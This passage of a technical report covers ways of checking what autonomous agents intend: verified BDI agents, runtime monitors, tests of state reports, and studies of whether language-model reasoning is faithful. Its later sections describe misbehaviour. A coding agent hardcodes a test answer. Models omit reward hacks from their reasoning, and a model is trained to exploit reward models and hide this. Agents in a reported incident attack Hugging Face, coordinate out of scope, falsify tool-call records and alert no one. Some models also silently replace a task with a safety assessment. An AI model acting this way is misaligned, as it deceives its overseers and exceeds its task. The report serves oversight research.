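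In 2012, AJPF took almost two hours to confirm the property after the repair. Other properties may take more or less time, but twenty checks of that length would take about 40 hours, so a team that changes its plans every day couldn't repeat all twenty after each change.

### Wrong beliefs, missing reasons and misleading names

Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, and that it never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They explicitly don't try to prove that nothing bad ever happens. Similarly, AJPF might prove that the rescue robot never lifts a slab while it believes someone is underneath. The proof would still be correct if dust hid the person from the camera and the robot lifted the slab.

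Such a mistake would often start in a learned classifier. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues explain in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that neural networks are hard to verify because they can have millions of parameters, lack a formal specification, and are sensitive to small changes in the environment. Their method first checks the rest of the system as if perception were perfect. It then calculates the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the whole system stays safe. They propose monitoring the outputs against this assumption while the system runs. Such a monitor could limit the harm from a bad classification, but it wouldn't explain why the network made it.

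The agent's own choices may also lack a reason, since Gwendolen by default chooses according to the order of the queue and of the plans. A tester can check whether an explanation mentions this ordering by swapping the two rubble plans in the program. With the same beliefs and goals, the robot will now clear a heap that it would have mapped before. If the explanation cites only `rubble` and `arm_free`, which were also true before the swap, it leaves out the plan order that changed the behaviour.

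Names can mislead too. AJPF would treat a belief called `safe` the same way if it were called `x17`, so a proof about `safe` is not evidence of safety until someone has checked when the agent stores that belief. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned in 1976 against naming parts of a program after abilities they might not have. Webster and colleagues likewise call the BDI architecture metaphorical.

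A tester can check a name by replacing it with a code and asking a colleague to describe what the code does from the program alone. If `x17` replaces `mapped`, the colleague might write, "The agent stores x17 after it sends the scan command, and then stops considering the mapping plan." This description doesn't imply that the map is complete.

### When the environment breaks an assumption

A proof also depends on the model of the environment. In *Recognising assumption violations in autonomous systems verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) point out that if the real environment falls outside the model, the verification no longer guarantees good behaviour. They therefore verify the agent against the model with AJPF, then use a runtime monitor to compare the same model with what happens while the agent runs. They write the model as a trace expression, a formal description of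 the sequences of events that can occur. Their published data include two agents for cruise control.

In an invented case of this kind, a car in the model goes above the speed limit only if the agent has just told it to accelerate. The agent stops accelerating at the limit, so AJPF proves that the car never exceeds it. Then the real car goes down a steep hill and exceeds the limit without any command. The agent may have no plan for this, because it could never happen in the model. The trace expression doesn't allow "above the limit" without "accelerate" before it, so the monitor raises an alarm.

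The alarm means that the proof no longer applies, whether or not the agent has done anything wrong. During testing, the developers could add the hill to the model and run AJPF again, which would show that the agent needs a plan for braking. On the road, the car could hand control to the driver or switch to a simpler failsafe system. The state report should show the alarm next to the goal, because "keep to the speed limit" would still describe the goal accurately even as the car sped up.

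The monitor depends on the same sensors as the agent. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose giving an agent a model of its own components. If a sensor should send 20 updates a second and sends only ten, the agent can detect the fault. A sensor that has lost its calibration but still sends updates at the right rate is harder to detect. For example, if a speedometer were stuck just below the limit, the monitor would not detect that the vehicle was speeding downhill. To catch this kind of fault, the agent would also need a description of the data to expect.

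Somebody also has to decide what to monitor. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) quotes the view that specifying these requirements is the biggest bottleneck in runtime verification. The checking itself is easier. For trace expressions, the time it takes usually grows in proportion to the length of the trace.

Monitors can have bugs too. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares a monitor for agents that use language models with an independent program, MonPoly. On 18 recorded traces from simulated medical evacuations, both flagged the same six of 32 time points. This is good evidence that the monitor applies its rules correctly, though both programs would miss a danger that the rules left out.

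### Testing the report on a running agent

To check a state report, a tester needs a simulator, a way to edit the agent's state, and a log of the robot's movements that doesn't come from the agent. For the first two tests below, the tester runs the robot twice from the same saved state, once unchanged and once with a single change. Before the second run, the tester should write down what the report implies will happen, since almost any behaviour can seem reasonable afterwards.

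1. **Swap or remove a goal.** If the tester changes the goal from searching the third floor to searching the second, the robot should go to the second. If the screen changes but the robot still heads for the third, its route is coming from somewhere else, perhaps from a destination stored in the route planner. Next, the tester removes `floor_searched` while the robot is clearing a heap. The robot should carry on clearing, because that intention responds to the rubble. If the screen had given the search as the reason for clearing, this result would show that the screen was wrong.

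2. **Inject a false percept.** The tester reports rubble in an empty corridor. The screen should show the belief `rubble`, and the robot should scan a heap that isn't there. This is a pass, because the report correctly describes a mistaken robot. If the screen shows `rubble` but the robot never responds to it, the belief may not be connected to any plan. If the robot starts scanning and the screen shows no new belief, the display is out of date or is reading the wrong data.

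3. **Replay the trace.** The tester feeds the recorded percepts and messages to the agent in their original order. This extends the rerun of a single TriQPAN record to a whole run, and a different choice points to the same faults: a missing input or changed code. An agent without that pattern may also choose at random, so it might clear a heap that it mapped the first time.

4. **Compare intentions with actions.** For every movement in the arm's log, the tester finds the intention that was on the screen just before it. If there was none, another module may have moved the arm. If the intention appeared only after the movement, the report was accurate but too late for a veto. If the screen showed that the agent had sent `lift_stones` and the arm stayed still, the fault is probably in the link to the arm or in the arm controller.

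*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies similar logic to explanations of other kinds of agent. The method is to change the situation, rerun the agent's model and observe the action. A claim counts as refuted if, for example, removing the supposedly critical feature does not change the action. When no such test is feasible, the claim stays uncertain unless there is other strong evidence.

This rule can be too strict when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the rescue robot returns to base whenever its battery is low or the control room recalls it. If both happen at once, removing only one doesn't change what the robot does, so the tester might wrongly reject both reasons. The tester should also remove both together. If the robot then stays where it is, and returns when either one is restored, each reason was sufficient by itself.

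The same approach suits the explanations that Winikoff's method builds from a goal-plan tree. A tester could remove a goal or reverse a belief or preference that the explanation cites, and see whether the action changes. If the explanation is that the academic "preferred his own card to a colleague's", reversing that preference in the agent should make him go to the colleague. If the program has no such preference, the explanation came from a tree that doesn't match the program.

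Passing a few dozen tests is weak evidence that a report is reliable. If it is wrong in 1 per cent of situations, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss the error is:

```
0.99^n        n = 100: about 37 per cent
              n = 300: about 5 per cent
```

These figures apply only if the tests resemble the situations the robot will meet. For example, testing it on three hundred heaps of clean bricks in a well-lit laboratory would reveal little about how accurate its reports are in dusty conditions.

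The checks also go out of date. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual separation between assurance during development and assurance in operation, because the resulting arguments can't adapt when the system changes. For a state report, the kind of change determines which checks to repeat. If the agent gets a new plan, the tester should run AJPF again. A retrained classifier can break the assumptions about the environment without any change to the agent's code, so the tester should repeat the tests with real sensor data and review what the monitor allows. A new word in the dictionary can make the report false even if the agent and its sensors stay the same.

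## Agents whose goals are not written down

The checks on a BDI agent's report rely on its stores of goals and intentions, which a language-model agent doesn't have. A language-model agent's next action depends on the text that its program sends to the model and on the model's weights. The weights are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and none of them is labelled as a goal.

An overseer still needs to know the agent's goal, intention and stage of reasoning, so a designer has to find the nearest equivalents. For example, a developer might tell a coding agent, which edits a software project's files and runs commands, "The date parser fails on 29 February. Fix it, and don't change the tests."

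| Item | In a BDI agent | In the coding agent | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A goal in one of its intentions | The instructions in the text sent to the model | The developer, the agent's maker and sometimes others |
| Intention | The selected intention's stack | The pending tool call, or the current entry in a task list | The model |
| Stage | The interpreter's place in its cycle | The surrounding program's place in its loop | The program |

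### The loop, the tool call and the task list

The surrounding program repeats a loop much like this one:

1. It puts together the input: instructions, earlier messages and the latest tool results.
2. It sends the input to the model and waits.
3. It reads the output. If there is no tool call, the agent has finished or is asking a question.
4. It checks whether the tool call needs approval.
5. It runs the tool.
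6. It adds the result to the record and starts again.

The program can always report exactly which of these steps it has reached, but this stage is less informative than a BDI agent's. Gwendolen has separate stages for selecting an intention, finding plans and choosing one. In the coding agent, anything of that kind happens inside step 2, which lasts perhaps forty seconds, and during that time the screen can show only "waiting for the model".

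The pending tool call is the best evidence of what the agent will do next. After step 3, the program holds the exact text of the call and can wait for a veto before running it. The display has to show enough for the developer to judge the call, which for `run fix.sh` includes the contents of the script. A tool call covers only one step, while a BDI intention usually includes the steps that follow.

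For the later steps, many coding agents keep a task list, which the model writes and updates:

```
[done]      reproduce the failure
[current]   correct the leap-year rule
[next]      run all the tests
```

The program returns this list to the model as part of the input but doesn't use it to choose the next step, and the list may or may not affect what the model does. The model can mark a task as done without doing it, or edit another file while "correct the leap-year rule" is still the current entry. A display should therefore label the list "written by the model" and put the pending tool call above it.

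The instructions are an exact record of what people asked for, but the model may also follow a sentence that reads like an order in a web page, a project file or another agent's message. The display should therefore give the source of each instruction.

It should also read them from the latest input. In a long session, many programs replace older messages with a summary to stay within the limit on input length. If the summary leaves out "don't change the tests", a screen that copied the developer's first message would keep showing a rule that the model no longer receives.

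### What neither the record nor the model's account contains

The program's log of inputs, tool calls and results is exact as long as the agent can't alter it. The model's task list, reasoning and messages to the developer are its own account of its work. If the log shows that the model wrote "I corrected the leap-year rule", the model did write that, but it may not have corrected the rule.

Training also leaves a model with dispositions, tendencies that are not in its instructions and may not appear in its own account. A model that was rewarded whenever the tests passed may tend to satisfy them by the shortest route. The coding agent could then add a line that returns the right answer for the one date in the test and leave the leap-year rule unchanged. The developer could find that line by reading the tool call, but the tendency behind it would not appear anywhere on the screen, including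 in the instructions to fix the parser and the task list with the leap-year rule.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which a disposition from alignment training, which is meant to make models safe and helpful, overrode the task. In GPT-4o, the most common failure was a silent override, in which the reasoning covered the structure of the documents but contained no mention of departing from the task. Claude's reasoning more often looked responsible, but the model had replaced the task with a safety assessment. A monitor could detect this only by comparing the reasoning with the original instruction, which is a good reason to show the two side by side. When a model reasoned explicitly towards doing the task faithfully, it nearly always did.

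A tester can check whether the task list affects the agent by adapting the swap test for BDI goals. She saves the state just before a call to the model, changes the current entry from "correct the leap-year rule" to "improve the error messages", and compares the next tool calls. A model's output is often partly random, so one run of each version isn't enough. If the agent edits the leap-year rule in 18 of 20 runs with the original entry and in 17 of 20 with the new one, the entry probably has little influence. A display that presented it as the agent's intention would then be misleading.

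### Planting a hint

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or call a tool. This passage could serve as the missing report of goals and intentions if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Researchers have tested whether it does, mostly by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it in its reasoning.

The test has four steps. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. She then asks the same question with a hint towards a particular wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, she counts the hint as having influenced the answer. Finally, she checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

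```
faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint
                    / all influenced answers
```

If a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 70 of those cases, the rate is 70 per cent. Questions on which the model kept its answer don't count, since the hint had no visible effect.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the answers it influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates a little before they levelled off. The team also studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in how its answers are scored. The models' reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2 per cent of the time. This is the most worrying result for the coding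 agent, because returning a fixed answer for the tested date is the same sort of exploit.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six hints per question. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models and averaged 69.7 per cent overall. Size explained little of the difference, as two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

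Young's rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in his test against 39 per cent in theirs. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement. So the gap is not good evidence that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

The choice of judge also matters. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. His second method searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. On the same answers, the second method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent:

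| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the first method and top by the second. The keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. The keyword search would count a model as faithful if it wrote "the professor's view is interesting, but I'll work it out myself" and then chose the professor's answer. A buyer who sees a faithfulness rate for an agent should ask what the judge counted as acknowledgement.

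Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, but hints about an answer they had supposedly given before in only 35.5 per cent. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An overseer may therefore get a much poorer account of influences that look ordinary than of those that look improper.

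Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6 per cent of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. If a coding agent behaves similarly, a developer who reads only its closing message will miss much of what was in its reasoning.

### What the hint test can miss

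Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short account of a model's computation has to leave something out, because the computation is spread over a huge number of operations. Many of the passages that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including over half of them in some models. When the models had a larger budget for generating reasoning, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could change the answer by influencing the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option C first and then find reasons to choose it.

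This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning a fabrication, but it is less helpful to an overseer, because reasoning that omits the real cause can mislead her whether or not the model also invented a false one. If the coding agent's reasoning discusses leap years at length but omits that the agent is writing code to pass one test, the developer will still approve the wrong change.

The test can also count a chance change as the hint's effect. Young asked each model each question only once without a hint, and a model may change its answer for reasons other than the hint. Suppose 10 of 100 switches to the hinted option happened by chance, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 of the other 90. The measured acknowledgement rate would be 70 per cent, but the true rate would be about 78 per cent.

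Other methods don't need a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes pairs of questions that can't both be answered yes, such as "Is the first bridge longer than the second?" and "Is the second longer than the first?" If a model answers yes to both and argues for each answer in a different way, at least one argument is unlikely to be the real source of the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. Young also describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who shortened Claude models' reasoning or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks, so a good result on exam questions may not carry over to editing code.

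In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. They still support using it for communication and monitoring, as long as anyone who bases a claim about a model on its reasoning also reports how faithful that reasoning is. Monitoring does not require full faithfulness. If a model tends to mention a test's weakness before exploiting it, a monitor can catch many exploits even though the reasoning omits other influences. How well monitoring works depends on the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

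### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Asking the model what it is doing may not avoid these problems, because it can produce a plausible answer from what people have written about minds and machines, without drawing on anything inside itself. To test for this, a researcher has to know what is inside the model when it answers.

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tests whether a model can report a concept inserted into its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt about a particular word and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern associated with that word. He then told the model that researchers could insert thoughts into it, added the pattern during the conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything and what it was about. The word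 appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model couldn't find the answer by reading. For a trial to count as a success, the model also had to report the insertion before writing the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was inserted at the best place and strength. False alarms were rare. It did worse at other settings. It often missed weak insertions, and very strong ones could make its output incoherent.

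These figures make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all conversations contain an insertion, and the model detects 20 per cent of them with no false alarms. After a "no", the chance that there was an insertion is:

```
0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44
```

The "no" lowers the chance only from 50 to 44 per cent. If a coding agent's reports were about this reliable, a developer who asked whether it had an unstated aim and got a "no" would learn very little.

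In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the matching concept into the model's activations before that word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. This suggests that the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. It also means that a model can give a false account of its intentions when those activations are misleading.

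There are several reasons not to conclude more from the results. Inserted patterns are artificial, and a model that can detect one may be unable to report a goal that arose in the ordinary way. An inserted pattern also makes related words more likely, and this effect, combined with a general sense that something is abnormal, could explain part of a model's success. Models also often added details that nobody could check, such as how the thought felt. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context. The experiments support using a model's answers as leads to investigate, but not entering them in the "goal" field of a state report.

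### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

In an audit, researchers look for an objective that a model acquired in training, without relying on the model to disclose it. They can measure how well audits work by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first gave it invented documents describing dozens of such errors, for example that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal this. The model then also exploited errors from the documents that it had never practised exploiting, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it had practised.

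Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training documents, looked for suspicious behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into patterns that people can often interpret.

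This is encouraging for a company that audits its own model, but less so for its customers, who often can't see the weights or the training data. The task was also easier than a real audit because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data contained documents that described it. A tendency to pass tests by taking shortcuts could instead come from millions of separate rewards, with no document that mentions it.

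An overseer can use an audit to learn what a live report may omit, but the audit can't replace the live report because it takes place before or between uses of the model. If an audit found that the coding agent's model tends to write code for particular tests, the display could put a warning beside every edit that includes a value from a test file. The developers would have to repeat the audit after further training, since the training can change this tendency without changing anything on the screen.

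### Inferring aims after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks went outside those tasks and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to work out what the agents were aiming for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on a message board they were not supposed to have.

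Each agent was instructed to break into a target program through one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. A state report based on the instructions would have shown the assigned task as the goal of every agent, including the roughly 700 that joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. Finding the answers seemed to matter less, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. Part of the evidence is a classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

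| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, or nearly four motives per agent, so a display with room for one goal would have omitted most of them. The classification also named a primary motive for each agent. For around 60 per cent it was understanding or reaching the scorer, and for roughly 30 per cent it was solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

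The counts are uncertain. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so other AI agents assigned the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

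The main conclusion is better supported than any single number in the table. The agents also discussed the scorer in their messages to one another, which are a separate record from their reasoning. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give others information about the scorer. Behaviour that puts an agent's own task at risk is stronger evidence of its aim than a sentence in its reasoning. The end of the attack is weaker evidence. Activity fell when the agents had found little about the scorer, which fits the conclusion, but many runs also stopped at that time for unknown reasons.

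The incident also shows that a program's records can be less reliable than a model's own account. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, so that the command or result on record was not the real one. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it might have missed subtler ones. The agents falsified the calls because they expected the scorer to read their actions. They showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, and some of it described the falsification openly. A designer should therefore record tool calls on a machine that the agent can't reach, and compare those records with the agent's reasoning.

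Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received assignments that came, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. A display that listed only the original instructions as goals would omit these assignments. Although many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, METR's search found only three to six that considered alerting a person to such activity, and none that alerted anyone. An overseer can't rely on an agent to raise the alarm, even when its reasoning contains all the information she would need to do so.

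### Attributing intentions from behaviour

Some agents produce no text. A robot trained by trial and error has a policy, a learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, but no reasoning to read. In *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues attribute intentions to such an agent by watching it act.

The method turns each situation into a short list of facts, such as "holding a dish" and "the soup is ready". Each combination of facts is a state. A program counts what happens over many runs to estimate how often the agent takes each action in each state and which state follows. These estimates form a policy graph, in which states are points and actions are the links between them.

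A person then proposes a desire, which consists of an action and the states in which it would be desirable. For a cleaning robot, this could be docking with the charger when the battery is low and the charger is near. The agent's intention to fulfil the desire, from a given state, is the probability that it will do so, added up over all the routes in the graph that lead there. Suppose a trained rescue robot faces a heap and has one route to lifting stones. It drives up 60 per cent of the time, gets within reach in 90 per cent of those attempts, and then lifts 80 per cent of the time:

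```
intention to lift = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432
```

The overseer sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability at which she will attribute an intention to the agent. She would say this robot intends to lift stones if the threshold were 0.4, but not if it were 0.5. With a low threshold she can explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more explanations turn out wrong. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure both effects by how often the agent has an attributed intention and how often it fulfils the intentions attributed to it.

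The tests used agents that cook onion soup together in a video game, with graphs built from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. In one state, an agent stood in front of a finished pot, holding a dish. Its intention to serve the soup was 0.505, just over the threshold of 0.5. The program's explanation for using the pot was that this raised the intention to serve by 0.08. The program could also list the steps that would follow: pick up the soup, move right, move down and serve.

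The value was low because the agent gave up on serving nearly half the time. Its partner often picked up a dish too and got stuck with no soup to put in it, so the agent frequently left the serving to its partner. The researchers looked for this reason because they saw the low value, which a bare statement that the agent "intends to serve" would have hidden.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that the number depends on both what the agent chooses and what its surroundings allow. A second rescue robot might always drive up and always lift when it can, but get within reach only 43.2 per cent of the time because the floor is uneven. Its intention would also be 0.432. Montese therefore proposes also reporting the potential intention, the probability the agent would reach if it always chose the best action for that desire. This is 0.9 for the first robot, so it often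 chooses not to lift, and 0.432 for the second, so it is already doing all it can.

Montese and colleagues have also applied policy graphs to real driving data. Their program can explain that a car stopped because it had a high intention of avoiding a collision, and can identify undesirable behavior such as ignoring stop signs.

A policy graph gives an overseer evidence that doesn't depend on how the agent describes itself. But it contains only the desires that somebody thought to propose, and it can't explain a course of action that never occurred in the recorded runs. In one kitchen, an agent spent 80 per cent of its time waiting for onions, and the method attributed no intention to it while it waited. A BDI agent in the same position could show a suspended intention to cook. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have no explicit intentions, in which case attributing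 intentions to them helps predict their behaviour but doesn't describe what is inside them.

The method would be hard to apply to the coding agent. Only a few facts matter in a kitchen, but a software project can be in a vast number of states, most of which occur once. A designer could use broad categories such as "tests failing" and "editing a test file". The graph might then show that the agent edits a test file in 8 per cent of the sessions in which a test has failed three times. That would be a useful warning about the agent's tendencies, but it wouldn't show what the agent is about to do in the current session.

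### Combining a language model with a BDI agent

Another approach is to give the language model only part of the work and keep the goals and intentions in a BDI agent. How much of its state the agent can still report depends on which part the model does.

The safest place for the language model is between the agent and the person. ChatBDI (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) uses one to translate between people's sentences and the formal messages that BDI agents exchange. Mauri and Minor's plan to have a model reword their tricycles' explanations is similar. The agent still chooses from its own beliefs and plans, so a report copied from them is faithful by construction. But the translation can be wrong in either direction. If the control room asks for "the floor above the second" and the model turns this into a goal for the second floor, the robot will pursue the wrong goal and report it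 faithfully. The screen should show the stored goal next to the original sentence so that the control room can confirm it before the robot sets off.

A model could also choose among the agent's plans. When both `map_area` and `clear_area` apply, the interpreter could send the model a description of the heap and adopt the plan it names. The report would still show which plan the robot had adopted and what it would do next, but not the reason for the choice, which would be inside the model. A model checker could still verify the robot's behaviour without knowing that reason, by treating the model's answer like a sensor reading and exploring both possibilities. A proof that the robot never lifts stones while it believes someone is underneath would then hold whichever plan the model picked.

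If the model writes new plans while the robot is running, that proof doesn't cover them, because they didn't exist when the checker ran. The overseer can read each new plan before the robot adopts it, and the interpreter can reject any plan that contains an action outside an approved list. Neither measure reveals why the model proposed the plan. Montese asks whether we can always reliably explain an agent whose design includes language models, and leaves the question open.

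The same division could help with the coding agent. A small BDI agent could hold the goals `parser_fixed` and `tests_unchanged`, leave the editing to a language model, and compare the test files before and after each tool call. The developer could then trust the reported goal and stage, and the program would detect a changed test regardless of what the model wrote about it. It would not detect the line that returns a fixed answer for 29 February, because that line makes the failing test pass without changing the test. The developer would need to add another check for that, such as running the parser on leap years that were not shown to the model.

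## Testing whether the report helps people

The firefighter may approve a bad plan even after reading a faithful and timely state report. She might misunderstand `clear_area`, only glance at the screen while talking on the radio, or assume that a robot with such a clear display must have checked the wall behind the heap. Testing the agent alone won't reveal these problems, so a designer has to decide what would count as helping people and then test the report with them.

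### What studies measure

A display can improve one of these outcomes and leave another unchanged, or make it worse:

| Outcome | Typical measure | Bearing on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | People rate or rank explanations | Weak, though people may ignore a report they dislike |
| Trust | People rate how far they trust the agent | Depends on whether the agent deserves it |
| Understanding | People describe what the agent is doing, and a marker compares this with the program | Necessary for spotting many errors, but not sufficient |
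| Catching errors | People approve or stop decisions, some of which are wrong | Direct |
| Workload and response time | Questionnaires, bodily measures, seconds | Limits how many decisions a person can review, and whether a veto comes in time |

*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017) describes the job of supervising several unmanned vehicles as evaluating the agent's decisions, diagnosing problems and knowing when to reject a wrong decision. Counting how many of the agent's errors people catch comes closest to measuring that job. The study also needs to count how often people stop the agent when it is right, because otherwise an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

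How much people like a report is the easiest outcome to measure, but they can like a report that doesn't help them. Winikoff cites Amitai and colleagues (2024) as evidence that people may prefer less effective explanations.

### Watching a robot with and without a display

The closest evidence on state reports comes from *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017). Its robot, R5, is a small tracked machine that searches a pen for people. R5 isn't a BDI agent, but it has six drives that work much like goals: sleep, protect the motors, look ahead while moving, detect a human, avoid an obstacle, and roam. Each drive has a priority and a condition that releases it, and a more urgent drive can interrupt another partway through. A screen showed observers a diagram of the drives, without explanation, and highlighted the parts of the plan that were running. Observers could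 therefore see what the robot was set to do and which drive it was acting on, but nothing as detailed as Gwendolen's stages of reasoning.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched an online video of the robot that lasted about five minutes, and 23 of them saw a version that included the display. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, usually for at least three minutes, and the screen was on for 27 of them. Everyone answered open questions, such as what the robot's task was and why its lights flashed. A researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy without knowing which group it came from.

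| | Video only | Video and display | Live robot only | Live robot and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Mean accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display raised accuracy by about 0.9 standard deviations in both experiments, a large effect that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0065 and 0.0013). The paper gives both scores out of 6, but the live experiment seems to have included a fourth question, which would make its maximum 8.

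People were poor judges of how well they understood the robot. In the video experiment, about the same share of each group said they understood the robot's objective, but the group with the display described the robot far more accurately. A designer who had only asked people whether they understood what the robot was doing would have concluded that the display made no difference.

Many people who saw the display still understood the robot poorly. Even some participants with degrees in science or engineering guessed wrongly about it. One thought the robot might be making a 3D map and wondered whether it was going to throw something into a bucket. Scores varied more among people who saw the display than among those who didn't, so the display probably helped some people much more than others.

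Almost nobody recognised the robot's "sleep" drive. In the video, the screen highlighted "sleep" whenever the robot stood still with its lights off, but only one person in the group with the display gave this as the reason it stopped. The wording of the question was part of the reason, because some people thought it meant the short pauses in which the robot scanned its surroundings. For the live experiment, Wortham and colleagues added "when all its lights go out" to the question, and six people answered correctly. At least 21 of the 27 people who saw the display therefore did not. Showing a label on a screen is not enough to make people connect it with what the robot is doing.

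The live experiment has a weakness: the researchers switched the screen on and off for periods over three days instead of assigning each visitor at random. The visitors who saw the screen were eight years younger on average, and nine of them had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with five in the other group. The video experiment had more similar groups and produced nearly the same result as the live one, so the differences in age and education probably don't explain the whole effect.

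In the video experiment, people who saw the display were also more likely to say that the robot was thinking, although they didn't rate it as more intelligent. The first difference was only just significant (p = 0.050), and the live experiment didn't clearly repeat it. If the effect is real, a display could lead an overseer to assume that a robot is considering things its program doesn't include, such as whether a heap is holding up a wall.

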